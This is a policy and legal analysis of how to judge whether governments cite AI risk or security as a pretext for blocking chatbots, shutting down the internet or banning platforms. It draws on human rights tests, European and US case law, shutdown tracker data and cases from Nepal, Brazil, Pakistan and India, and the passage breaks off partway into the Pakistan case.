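# AI Safety as a Pretext for Repression: Evidence from Internet Shutdowns, Platform Bans and the Courts

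## What a pretext is and how courts test restrictions

Governments restrict access to AI tools by blocking chatbots, ordering developers to withdraw models, or limiting who may use them. When they give reasons, they often cite the dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks, manipulation, deepfakes or harm to children. This report calls that AI-risk framing. Many of those dangers are real. Threats to security and public order can be real too, and governments have cited both while cutting off the internet during protests and elections. When a state says an AI tool is too dangerous for the public, how can an outsider tell whether that is the real reason for restricting it?

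An outsider who did not witness the decision has to judge it from the text of the order, the evidence officials chose to publish, and the order's timing and reach. Courts have worked from similar material for decades. Sometimes they examine whether a law allows the measure, whether it was needed, and whether a milder one would have worked. Much less often, they examine the officials' real aims. A measure can pass one of these inquiries and fail the other.

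### Overreactions, mixed motives and pretexts

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real or main reason for a measure. A government that says it is restricting a chatbot because the chatbot gave a user working instructions for breaking into a power company's network is not using a pretext if that is in fact its main reason.

The government might order the developer to switch off that capability until engineers have fixed it, which would be a sincere and proportionate measure. If frightened officials who know little about the technology instead blocked every chatbot in the country for a year, that would be a sincere overreaction. It would harm users as much as a dishonest ban would, but better information might change the officials' minds. The motive is mixed if ministers do worry about the power grid but are also pleased that a chatbot which answers questions about a corruption scandal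 will be unavailable before the election. The safety concern is a pretext if ministers have wanted the chatbot gone ever since it started answering those questions, and the power company gives them something to cite.

The danger is equally real in all these versions, so showing that it exists does not settle whether it is a pretext. That depends on the officials' motives. If anything, a real danger makes better cover than an invented one, since independent experts will vouch for it in good faith. A rough test is whether the same officials would have issued an equally broad order at the same time if the tool had been politically harmless, though outsiders can rarely answer that directly. Motives can also differ within a government. Security officials may be sincerely worried while the president's staff are thinking about the election.

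### The human rights test, worked through on an exam

The most widely applicable standard comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most states. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium. People who ask a chatbot questions are at least seeking information, so blocking it restricts their right whether or not the software has rights of its own. Under Article 19.3, restrictions must be "provided by law" and necessary for one of a short list of purposes. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained how to apply this test in *General comment No. 34* (2011), which carries authority but does not bind states. The test has four requirements: legality, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

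In a hypothetical country of 1.4 billion people, 12.9 million are about to sit a school-leaving exam. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) gives that figure as the actual number of people who registered for China's university entrance exam in 2026. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so it is used here only as a source of facts. To prevent cheating, the hypothetical country's education ministry orders telecom companies to block all chatbots nationwide during exam hours, a milder step than the full internet shutdowns that some governments impose for exams.

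The first test is legality. In the Committee's reading, a rule counts as law only if the public can find it, it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it does not give officials unfettered discretion. A published exam-security act that names the services, the hours and the responsible official would qualify, but a telephone call from the ministry would not. A clause in a telecoms act that lets a minister suspend any service "in the public interest" would probably fail too.

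Next, the ministry must show a legitimate aim. The treaty allows only the protection of the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. It doesn't mention fair exams, but the ministry can argue that cheating harms honest candidates or threatens public order. It would probably succeed, because states usually pass this test, even when they have a hidden aim. In *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights conceded that governments have "a relatively easy task" in showing a legitimate aim, even when the other side argues cogently for a hidden one. Cases in which it had rejected the official aim were "few and far between".

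Necessity is harder to show. The block must help prevent cheating, and it must be the least intrusive measure that might do so. It would help somewhat, because a candidate could no longer photograph a question and send it to a chatbot, but he could still message a relative or run a small model stored on his phone.

China's exam halls used several less intrusive instruments in 2026. ETtoday's *中國高考多地啟用AI巡查系統 交頭接耳也逃不過偵測* (2026) summarises rules under which carrying in a phone, smartwatch or smart glasses counts as cheating, even if the candidate never uses the device. CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026) reports that candidates in several provinces took off their glasses in front of a camera so that invigilators could inspect them. In some halls, software scanned the video feed for whispering or page-turning and sent suspicious clips to a human reviewer.

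There was also a technical option, which was to disable chatbots' photo-answering function during exam sessions. For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026), two journalists in Shenzhen stood outside an exam centre and sent a screenshot of a mock exam paper to Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. One got a notice that the function was off during exam sessions and would return after each one; the other, on a different brand of phone, got only an upload error. Once the exam had begun, three other chatbots refused the same picture. The lock affected two people who were not taking the exam, but it removed only one function for a few hours. *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), by three radio journalists in Shandong, described such locks as an industry consensus and denied that anyone had blocked AI across the board. If officials had quietly asked for the locks, their legality would again be in question,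 because users cannot read an unpublished request.

The ministry could fairly reply that searches miss things, devices keep shrinking, and a country this size has a great many exam halls. The Committee's wording leaves room for this argument, because a milder measure counts only if it might actually achieve the purpose. But the burden is on the state to show the precise threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and a direct connection between that threat and the expression it restricts. The ministry should therefore produce numbers, such as how many candidates got a chatbot's answer past the invigilators last year. The block fails without such numbers, and even with them, switching off one function is still milder than blocking every chatbot.

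The remaining test is proportionality in the narrow sense, which is whether the benefit of a restriction justifies its harm. In the example, for every exam candidate, more than a hundred other people lose a tool they may use for work, translation or medical questions. In return, the ministry gets some extra protection against one way of cheating. The UN Human Rights Committee also considers generic bans on particular sites and systems incompatible with Article 19, and wants restrictions to target specific content. Supervision in the exam halls affects only the candidates, for a few hours, under rules they can learn in advance. Cameras that analyse their behaviour raise a privacy problem but hardly restrict free expression.

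The nationwide block therefore fails and supervision passes, but we can infer very little about motive from this. A block would fail in the same way whether the ministry panicked over one viral cheating video or wanted chatbots off during a week of student protests.

### Article 18 and the predominant purpose

The Committee adds that states may apply restrictions only for the purposes for which they were prescribed. The European Convention on Human Rights puts the same rule in a separate provision, Article 18. In its *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the registry of the European Court of Human Rights quotes the drafters' concern about measures taken "with the pretext of organising the exercise of these freedoms" that in fact suppress those freedoms.

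Until Merabishvili's case, the article had long been almost unusable. Judges presumed that governments acted in good faith, and applicants needed something like a written agreement or oral evidence to prove the improper aim. Başak Çalı pointed out on Verfassungsblog (2017) that such evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain.

Ivane Merabishvili, a former interior minister and prime minister of Georgia, was secretary general of the main opposition party when an investigator arrested him in May 2013 on charges that included vote-buying and abuse of office. The judges accepted that his arrest and detention served a permitted purpose, investigating a suspected crime. The judges then had to decide whether they also served another purpose and, if so, which purpose should decide the case.

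Their answer was the predominant purpose test, which Corina Heri described on Strasbourg Observers (2017) as an entirely new standard. A restriction breaches Article 18 if the permitted purpose was "in reality simply a cover" for something else, even if the restriction would otherwise have been lawful. There is no breach if the permitted purpose truly motivated the authorities, even if they also hoped for some other advantage. Which purpose predominated depends on all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and can change over time.

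Merabishvili alleged two hidden purposes, which the judges treated differently. One was that the authorities wanted him out of politics. The judges found this suspicion understandable, given the timing and the bitter rivalry between the parties, but not proved. A court had released his co-accused, another prominent figure in the party, on bail. Of 35 former senior officials facing charges, 14 were in detention and 14 were on bail, so the courts did not appear to be taking orders.

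He also claimed that men had taken him from his cell one night in December 2013 to see the chief prosecutor, who offered to release him in exchange for information about a former prime minister's death and an ex-president's bank accounts. This claim also lacked direct evidence, but this time the judges believed him. Officials said the prison's camera system had automatically deleted its footage after 24 hours, but a deputy minister who had overseen the system said it kept footage for a month, and footage from ordinary traffic cameras still existed 20 days after the event. A senior prison official who had told the media about the meeting lost her job soon afterwards and later retracted her account without a credible explanation. By the time of the meeting, the original grounds for detention had weakened. The judges concluded that the detention had begun as part of a criminal investigation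 but had become a way to extract information, and they found a breach by nine votes to eight.

For AI restrictions, the most useful point may be that a restriction's purpose can change over time. A government could block a chatbot for a sincere reason, then keep the block after seeing the developer fix the fault, because silencing the chatbot has become convenient. The date an order began therefore may not show why it is still in force.

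Three of the judges who voted to find a breach pointed out a weakness in the test. A government can attach an illegitimate aim to a legitimate one and avoid a finding of breach unless someone can show that the illegitimate aim was predominant. They thought that treating political persecution as predominant by default would have reduced the problem a little. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a government can nearly always cite some real danger.

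Article 18 breaches also cover a narrow range of cases, mostly the detention of politicians, journalists and activists. As of February 2026 the registry listed only two cases in which the Court had found a breach together with Article 10, the Convention's guarantee of free expression. The closest to a case about internet access is probably *Navalnyy v. Russia (no. 2)* from 2019, in which the Court found that a Russian opposition leader had been put under house arrest, with limits on his internet use, to suppress political pluralism. A ruling also does not guarantee compliance. The Court found in 2019 that Türkiye had detained the human rights defender Osman Kavala to silence him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 18* (2026) page, in August 2026 it was ruling on his conviction and continued detention contrary to two earlier judgments.

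### How US courts put the question

American judges use different terms, and the term "prior restraint" matters for orders like the one that took two AI models offline in June 2026. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops expression before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. For example, a judge imposes one by forbidding a newspaper to print an article, but not by awarding damages after it is published. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government must meet a heavy burden to justify one.

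For other restrictions on speech, much depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how demanding the court's test is. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a rule targets speech because of what it says. The government must then show a compelling interest and a rule drawn as narrowly as that interest allows, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies when a rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government then needs only an important interest, and the rule need not be the least restrictive option as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If the court decides that an order does not restrict speech, neither standard applies and the government's position is much stronger. Much of any American case about an AI tool is therefore likely to concern which standard, if any, applies.

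Neither standard requires a court to make a finding about motive, but applying either can reveal one. When a rule fits its stated aim badly, restricting harmless speech while leaving the supposed danger unaddressed, a judge has reason to question whether that aim was the real one.

### Six signs to look for

Outsiders can check six things about any restriction on the internet, a platform or an AI tool. None proves motive on its own, because each has an innocent explanation. The European judges were willing to infer a hidden purpose without direct proof, but they wanted the inferences to be strong, clear and consistent with one another.

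1. Legal basis. Officials who rely on a published law that fits the case have exposed themselves to challenge, and officials who rely on a vague emergency power, or cite nothing, have avoided it. Then again, the law may simply be older than the technology.

2. Evidence disclosed. A government with a real concern can usually describe the incident or the test that prompted it. It may have good reason to hold back details that would help attackers, but that is a reason to show them to a judge in private, or to publish them after a repair. Refusing to show them to anyone is harder to excuse.

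3. Timing. An order that arrives days before an election, or outlasts the danger it cites, deserves suspicion. In Merabishvili's case suspicious timing was not enough, and some AI risks really do peak at such moments: a deepfake of a candidate does the most damage just before the vote.

4. Breadth, in people, functions and time. Blocking a whole service because one function is dangerous looks bad, but it may only mean that the ministry was in a hurry and the telecom companies had no finer tool.

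5. Equal treatment of similar tools. If a rival product with the same fault stays online, and especially if the state or its friends own it, somebody ought to explain why. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to see a hidden motive in the mere application of a rule that covered everyone alike, even an unjustified one. This sign works better in one direction than the other, however. A ban on every chatbot treats them all equally and silences them all.

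6. Milder options tried. Did anyone ask the developer to fix the fault, or restrict the one function, before blocking the service? In an emergency there may have been no time. That excuse weakens with every week the block stays in place.

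## What shutdown records show about official reasons

Restrictions on AI tools are recent, but governments have been cutting off the internet for much longer. Researchers have recorded hundreds of cases, including what was happening at the time and what officials said about it, if anything. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or a communication service for a population or area. It may be a national blackout, a slowdown that makes the connection useless, or a block on one messaging app.

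Two organisations keep worldwide counts of internet shutdowns, and their figures can differ a lot. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio counted 11 shutdowns during school exams in 2025. The Internet Society, a non-profit, counted 59 in *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), using Pulse, a tracker it has run since 2019.

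### How the two trackers count

Access Now counts decisions to disrupt the internet, and defines one "instance" as a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with similar circumstances, justifications, methods and perpetrators. A single shutdown policy covering a whole exam season therefore counts once, while several snap decisions during weeks of protest count separately. In 2025 Rosson and Anthonio recorded six exam instances in Iraq, which together included 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region alone. Counting each cut separately would give 52, and Pulse's exam figures look much closer to that method.

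The trackers also count different events. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a blocked service only if the block is nationwide and the service is among the country's ten most popular. Access Now includes less popular services, such as the dating app Grindr in China, and counts a block again in every calendar year it lasts, because it reasons that leaders keep deciding to maintain it. It also counts internet cuts that armies cause with airstrikes or fuel embargoes. Access Now's list for 2025 includes a shutdown in the United States, whereas Pulse has recorded none in North America since it began.

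Both totals depend on who can observe shutdowns. India's figures are high partly because courts have ordered officials to publish shutdown orders. Access Now believes the military in Myanmar has probably carried out hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented. China has few entries because its everyday censorship leaves the authorities little need for shutdowns. A country's rank therefore reflects its openness as well as its conduct.

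Access Now's data list the trigger for a shutdown and the stated reason in separate columns, which is their most useful feature for the question of motive. The trigger is the event during which the shutdown occurred, as observers recorded it. The options include protests, elections, conflict, exam cheating and visits by government officials. The stated reason is whatever the authorities said, such as national security, public safety, false news or a technical fault, and it can also be "none". Other columns record whether any official acknowledged the shutdown and whether anyone cited a law.

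If police cut mobile data in a city during an opposition march and the interior ministry cites terrorism, the trigger is a protest and the stated reason is national security. The mismatch deserves a closer look, but it does not prove a pretext, because someone may have threatened to bomb the march. Access Now calls the trigger column "actual_cause", but most of its entries do not justify that name. A researcher can establish from news reports that a march took place, but has to judge whether it was the reason for the order.

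The Internet Society is more cautious and files an order under "government action" when it cannot confidently link the order to anything more specific. This was the largest category between 2019 and 2025, with 389 cases. Annual cases fell from 119 in 2019 to 22 in 2025, though the society suspects that part of the decline is due to the difficulty of identifying what triggered older shutdowns.

Access Now is also a campaign group that coordinates #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 organisations, and says in its annual report that "not a single shutdown is acceptable". That aim gives it some incentive to count shutdowns generously and interpret motives uncharitably. The Internet Society can't serve as a neutral check, because it belongs to the same coalition and uses the same definition, and Access Now uses its Pulse platform as a source.

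Outside researchers have checked part of the data. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared Access Now's entries with the records of IODA, a project that detects losses of connectivity from technical signals. Access Now had listed 82 nationwide shutdowns of the full network between January 2018 and August 2021, and 45 of them matched a drop that IODA had recorded. The other 37 are not necessarily errors, since IODA has poor coverage of mobile networks. The researchers did find some wrong start dates, for example where somebody had entered the publication date of a news article, but such mistakes are ordinary in a hand-built dataset. The dataset's judgements about causes are harder to check from outside.

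### Most protest shutdowns came without a reason

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They tied 125 to conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to exams. These groups overlap because protests also helped trigger six of the election shutdowns, in Cameroon, Pakistan, Tanzania and Venezuela. More than a hundred of the 313 had some other trigger.

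The conflict group is the largest, but it is a poor guide to how governments justify restrictions to their own citizens. It includes attacks on power stations, jamming and the seizure of satellite terminals. Official reasons play little part in cases like the January 2025 shutdown in Myanmar's Tamu township, where local junta forces cut internet and phone lines during the junta's air strikes on nearby towns. An aid worker there described watching the phone signal and running for the shelter whenever it dropped.

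Shutdowns during protests make a better comparison, because in these cases governments usually act against people they claim to be protecting. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of these shutdowns, even though Access Now counts any public statement or quotation from an official as acknowledgement. When officials acknowledged a shutdown, they cited national security or public safety, although most of the protests were against the government or organised by opposition parties.

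The percentage is based on a fairly small number of cases. Of the 64 protest shutdowns, 39 were in the Asia-Pacific region, and some of those were in India. Excluding India leaves between about 28 and 63, of which officials acknowledged roughly nine to 21. If researchers missed a few official statements, in a local newspaper or on provincial radio, counting them would change the percentage noticeably.

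Even so, it suggests that officials in this group more often gave no reason than a pretext. A pretext requires a stated reason, so at most a third of these shutdowns could have had one. The true share is probably lower, because protests do sometimes turn into riots and some of the officials who cited public safety may have meant it. A study of official reasons alone would miss most of the shutdowns.

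Some governments deny involvement in an outage. In Kenya in 2024, the internet failed during protests after the government had denied planning any restrictions, and internet providers blamed undersea cables. The Internet Society considers a deliberate shutdown likely. In Cameroon in 2025, providers blamed a fault at a cable landing station, while activists suspected the government, which had cut off the internet for 94 days in 2017. If the activists were right, the cable explanation concealed a shutdown order rather than giving a false reason for it. The 33% figure does not separate such denials from silence.

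Indian officials must give written reasons for a shutdown, and those reasons may be pretexts. In a country with no such rule, a minister who explains a shutdown merely gives critics something to attack, so he has an incentive to say nothing. A duty to give reasons may therefore increase the number of pretexts while making governments easier to hold to account, because a court can compare the stated reasons with the facts.

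### Shutdowns on days of elections, protests and coups

When officials don't explain a shutdown, its timing may reveal what they were reacting to. But the internet also fails by accident, most often in poor and authoritarian countries with weak infrastructure, the same countries where governments shut it down. Bischof and colleagues therefore studied deliberate shutdowns and accidental outages together. Their data from 155 countries included 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 national outages in 150. They asked how likely each was on a day when the country had an election, a protest or a coup.

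| Event that day | Chance of a shutdown | Chance of an accidental outage |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Protest | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Coup | 28.6% | 0% |
| None of that kind | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A shutdown was about 16 times more likely on an election day than on a day without one, nine times more likely on a day with a protest, and almost 300 times more likely on the day of a coup. Accidental outages were not significantly more likely on those days. The pattern held when the researchers compared days within the same country, so it isn't just that some countries have both troubled elections and frequent shutdowns.

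The 28.6% figure for coups is much weaker than it looks, because it represents two of only seven coups in the data. The protest data covered only autocracies and ended in 2019. The study also excluded blocked apps and regional shutdowns, which left out most of what happens in India, where 85% of the world's regional full-network shutdowns took place. More than 98% of election days had no national shutdown.

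Timing also helps distinguish deliberate shutdowns from accidental outages. In local time, 74% of shutdowns began exactly on the hour. More than half lasted a multiple of 30 minutes, against 15% of accidental outages, and two thirds began exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one. In Togo, after protests against a new constitution, Rosson and Anthonio report that the authorities slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September 2025. A government that blamed a technical fault would have had to explain why the fault occurred only during those hours.

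Such evidence can establish that somebody ordered a shutdown in response to a political event, but not what that person wanted to achieve. An interior minister who fears that rumours will set off killings on election night will choose the same hours for a shutdown as one who wants to stop the opposition from publishing its own vote count.

### State killing in Syria and riots in India

Researchers can also check whether the effects of shutdowns fit the official reasons. Campaigners often say that governments cut the internet to hide abuses. Rosson and Anthonio found 70 shutdowns in 2025 that occurred in the same area and period as grave abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes. This overlap is a strong reason for alarm, but it could have explanations other than concealment.

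Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, tested two of those explanations in Syria, where the regime shut down the entire internet several times during the civil war. She compared daily records of people killed by government forces with the dates of the blackouts. The records ran from March 2011 to September 2013, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. Government forces killed significantly more people around the blackouts, especially where they were fighting armed opponents.

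If the regime had been using internet blackouts to hide massacres, a larger share of deaths should have gone unrecorded on those days. Gohdes estimated the number of unrecorded deaths by comparing separate lists of the dead, a method she identifies in *Information Control & State Repression* (2014) as multiple systems estimation. If most names appear on several lists, few deaths are likely to be missing from all of them, but if the lists barely overlap, many probably are. She found no systematic increase in unrecorded killing during blackouts. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, she concluded that the regime was not concealing massacres in this way, "or at least that the strategy is not working".

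Her own explanation is that rebels used phones to coordinate attacks and find targets, so a blackout at the start of an offensive helped the army. That would be a kind of security purpose, but hardly that of protecting the public. The study covers only one war, and commanders may have timed both the offensive and the blackout in response to something else. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a blackout was meant to conceal an atrocity just because the two coincided.

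A working internet connection does not show that a government means well, either. In data for June 2013 to April 2014, Gohdes found that in provinces with full internet access, about one in four killings by the state targeted particular people, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with no access. Access may have let the regime find its opponents.

India offers a test of a more familiar reason, public order. After revoking the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, the government cut off phones and internet there. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked how he could cut communication between terrorists and their masters while keeping the internet open for everyone else. It's a fair question, because a state can't disconnect only terrorists. Human Rights Watch reports that in March 2023 the authorities also cut off mobile internet across the state of Punjab for three days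 to track down one separatist leader.

Shutdowns may not calm a region. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (a bandh is a general strike), compared protests in India with and without shutdowns. Shutdowns were associated with much larger increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest, and their effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more planning and communication than a riot, so people who are cut off may turn from marching to rioting. In an interview with HuffPost India (2019), he described the increase in violence as "approximately quadrupling" but warned that its size was hard to state with certainty. In Kashmir, protests and riots kept growing for four days after the blackout began.

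Officials cut the internet where they expect trouble, which weakens this comparison. A district magistrate might hear that a crowd is gathering with sticks and cut mobile data, and a riot might follow anyway. The statistics would then show a shutdown before a riot, although the shutdown did not cause the riot and may even have made it smaller. Rydzak's result is therefore stronger evidence against confident claims that shutdowns restore order than it is evidence that they cause violence.

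There is also some evidence for the official claim that online hatred feeds violence and that a shutdown can interrupt it. Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025), in *Online speech and communal conflict*, analysed 22.4 million posts from Koo, a social network popular among Hindu nationalists, together with reports of attacks on religious minorities. Hateful posts tended to precede attacks on Muslims and Christians. According to PRIO, the researchers' institute in Oslo, that connection disappeared when the authorities cut the internet. However, the connection could disappear without the total number of attacks falling, and Koo's users were not typical of India's population.

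The two studies are compatible, since a shutdown might stop some attacks that begin with a viral post and also make an angry crowd harder to predict. Judging officials' motives depends on what they knew. Rydzak pointed out in 2019 that after hundreds of shutdowns, no Indian government had published an assessment of whether they worked. He could not tell whether officials had no answer or did not like the one they had. If they never checked, they may have sincerely believed that shutdowns worked even if they didn't.

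### Exam shutdowns

Exam restrictions are the clearest evidence that a government can be sincere about its reason for a measure and the measure can still be unjustified. Rosson and Anthonio list six countries that restricted the internet for exams in 2025. Iraq and Syria cut it off altogether, Algeria and Jordan blocked messaging apps, and Kenya blocked one such app, Telegram, during national secondary school exams for the third year in a row. Sudan shut down mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period in July, during a civil war. In the Internet Society's data, exam-related cases rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025.

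The stated aim of exam shutdowns is to prevent cheating, and there are good reasons to believe it. The shutdowns recur every year with the exams and usually end with them, so they are poorly timed for suppressing protests. They also inconvenience loyal citizens, businesses and the government's own offices as much as anyone in the opposition. In Syria, the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's regime kept up its practice of cutting the internet for exams. The two sets of rulers had fought each other in a civil war and shared few political aims, but both had to deal with cheating in exams.

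Some doubt remains, since a government can be glad of an annual rehearsal. But nothing in the pattern requires that explanation.

Exam shutdowns still fail the human rights test, which requires the least intrusive means that might work. The Internet Society notes that candidates have cheated with ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces, and that Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi can work without the internet. The ministries' best reply would be that one paper leaked on a messaging app can reach every exam hall in the country, whereas an earpiece helps one candidate. In several years Syria's cuts began at two or four in the morning, according to Bischof and colleagues, presumably to stop leaked papers from circulating before the exam.

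That argument explains why a ministry might want to restrict internet access, but not why it has to shut off the whole internet. Algeria and Kenya have the same worry and block apps instead. Unless Iraq and Syria can show that blocking apps would fail, that option weakens their case for full shutdowns. The app blocks are not clearly justified either, since Kenya's ban on Telegram affects every user in the country, while searches like those in China's exam halls would affect only the candidates. By the third year of blocks, a ministry can no longer cite a lack of time, and it should have figures on cheating with and without them.

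Exam shutdowns do harm beyond the exam season because telecom companies can use the same procedure to carry out other orders to disconnect the public. In the region that the Internet Society defines as the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, 81% of recorded shutdowns were for exams, and telecom companies there have had years of practice in obeying such orders. Telecom users in Kenya have already experienced both the exam blocks and the unexplained failure during the 2024 protests.

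### From patterns to motives

A shutdown's length, like its timing, can help test the official reason for it. In the Internet Society's data, 71% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days. A shutdown that ends with the event that set it off is compatible with an honest or a dishonest reason, but one that continues long afterwards needs a new justification. The blackout in Jammu and Kashmir lasted more than 550 days in some form, and outages in Sudan and Yemen went on long after the fighting that triggered them. Length alone can mislead, though, since an outage in a war zone may continue because nobody can repair a severed cable.

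Officials may also be copying their neighbours. Among countries that had never had a recorded shutdown, the Internet Society found that the chance of a first one in a given year was 9.5% if a bordering country had one the year before, and about 1% if not. The society does not claim that one shutdown causes another, because neighbours share wars, refugees and election seasons. But the finding fits a motive other than sincere concern or deceit. A minister under pressure may do what the government across the border did, without much thought about whether it works.

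The closest test of pretext compares places that face similar threats under different political conditions. In *Strategic disruptions*, Miner (2025) made this comparison in India to test whether shutdowns followed security threats impartially, as officials often say, or followed political opposition. Her results fitted political targeting. According to a summary by UC Davis, where she took her doctorate, the authorities do not apply shutdowns evenly in response to threats. If two districts are equally dangerous and officials disconnect only the one that votes for their opponents, public safety cannot explain the difference. But it is hard to establish that two districts are equally dangerous, because police may know of threats that are missing from a researcher's dataset, and places with strong opposition parties also tend to have more protests.

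Even a convincing pattern across hundreds of shutdown orders does not show whether the official reason for any one order was a pretext. When a magistrate cuts mobile data during an opposition rally and cites public safety, a tracker can record the date, the network, the stated reason and the law he cited. A statistical study can add that magistrates in his state do this more often to the opposition. Neither can show whether he would have signed the same order for a ruling-party rally with as many angry people. The best evidence would be whether he signed one when such a rally took place, or his messages to the state capital on the day of the shutdown.

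## Platform bans: stated grounds and political setting

A platform ban is a state order that makes a named app or website unavailable to the public. It usually leaves more to examine than a shutdown, because officials have to name the service and the company behind it can respond in public or in court. The five bans compared here differ in who ordered them, how long they lasted and how much the authorities explained.

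| Ban | Legal instrument | Stated reason | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal: 26 platforms, 2025 | Ministry order under a 2023 directive | Failure to register | 4 days | Cabinet revoked it after police killed protesters |
| Brazil: X, 2024 | Supreme Court order | Defiance of court orders, no legal representative | 39 days | X complied |
| Pakistan: X, 2024 | Interior ministry letter to the telecom regulator | National security | Almost 15 months | Government restored access during a conflict with India |
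| India: 59 Chinese apps, 2020 | Order under section 69A of the Information Technology Act | Sovereignty, data security | More than five years | Still in force in August 2025 |
| Russia: WhatsApp and Telegram, 2025 | Orders carried out by the internet regulator | Fraud, terrorism, breaches of Russian law | More than a year | Still in force in October 2026 |

### Nepal and Brazil: bans for disobedience

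Nepal's 2023 directive required social media companies to register with the communications ministry. They also had to open a local liaison office and appoint a grievance officer, according to JURIST's *Nepal blocks 26 social media platforms in historic crackdown* (2025). Most of the large companies ignored the directive for two years. On 17 August 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that platforms had to register before operating, according to the press freedom group CPJ. The cabinet gave them seven days to register, and on 4 September the ministry told the telecom regulator to cut off those that had not, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X.

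The government had a respectable case for requiring platforms to register. If a woman in Nepal finds her photographs on a fake profile, the police need somebody at the company who will answer them. The ministry had sent several notices and promised that services could resume as soon as they registered. The Internet Society's *Content blocking in Nepal, 3 September 2025* records that TikTok, Viber and three smaller services had already done so, which shows that the demand could be met. The block list even included a Nepali app, Hamro Patro.

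The legal basis was weaker than it looked. The directive was not an act of parliament, and Bahab (2025) argued in *Nepal government misinterprets Supreme Court order to ban social media platforms* that ministers had misread the court's order. The ministry's notice, printed in Republica, described the purpose of registration as "the evaluation and monitoring of undesirable content". "Undesirable" covers much more than Article 19 of the Covenant allows states to restrict, which may explain why some companies did not register. The timing was also awkward, because young Nepalis had been using these platforms to mock the luxurious lives of politicians' children, but the court's ruling explains the date well enough.

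Breadth is the worst of the six signs here. The ministry cut off nearly every large social network and messaging app at once, in a country where many families depend on such apps to talk to relatives working abroad. It could have asked parliament for the power to fine the companies, or begun with one platform. Prasain (2025) reported in *Nepal lifts social media ban in wake of deadly crackdown* that police killed 19 protesters on 8 September. The cabinet revoked the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Rosson and Anthonio put the eventual death toll at more than 75. The Record's *Nepal lifts social media ban after deadly youth protests* quotes the communications minister, who did not regret the ban and said protesters had used it as a "pretext". He was partly right, since their anger about corruption was older than the ban.

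Ministers may well have wanted both to make foreign companies obey the law and to gain leverage over what the companies' users posted. Either motive would explain all of this.

In Brazil, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes imposed the ban on X. He was investigating online attacks on the country's democratic institutions, an inquiry that grew after supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the court and the presidential palace in January 2023. Moraes ordered X to block certain accounts, but the company refused some of the orders, calling them censorship. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in the country to have a legal representative. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one and suspended the service on 30 August when it did not.

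The order did well on several of the signs. It was public, it rested on existing law and it told X how to end the suspension. Rival platforms that obeyed the courts stayed online. Moraes had tried fines first, though to collect them he also froze the accounts of Starlink, a separate company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. X's defiance needed no proof, because Musk had announced it. But Moraes had issued many of the account orders under seal, so the public could not judge whether X should have obeyed them.

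Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. Five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension within three days, but one of them, Luiz Fux, objected to penalties for people who had no part in the case. The suspension was in force during the first round of municipal elections on 6 October, but this timing is not suspicious in itself, because X could have ended the suspension earlier by complying. Moraes lifted it on 8 October, after X had named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines.

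People who fear unjustified bans often want a judge to approve them first, but a better safeguard is review by a second judge who hears the company and can set the order aside. A judge approved Brazil's ban, but the judge who punished the company's disobedience had also issued the disputed orders. Nepal's ministry also cited the country's Supreme Court.

In both countries, the authorities banned a platform for breaking a compliance rule. Under such a rule they only have to show that the company disobeyed, not that anything on the platform is dangerous enough to justify cutting off every user. That suits a government with a hidden motive, but an honest one may have few other ways to enforce its law against a company with no staff or money in the country. Judging the motive behind a ban depends largely on whether the company can comply without betraying its users, and whether the ban ends once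 it complies.

### Pakistan and India: bans that stayed

Pakistan held a general election on 8 February 2024. On 17 February an official said publicly that he had taken part in vote-rigging, and the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan called for protests. Daily Times' *SHC orders govt to restore X within a week* (2024) dates the disruption of X to that day. The interior ministry had ordered the block by letter but gave no public explanation for two months.

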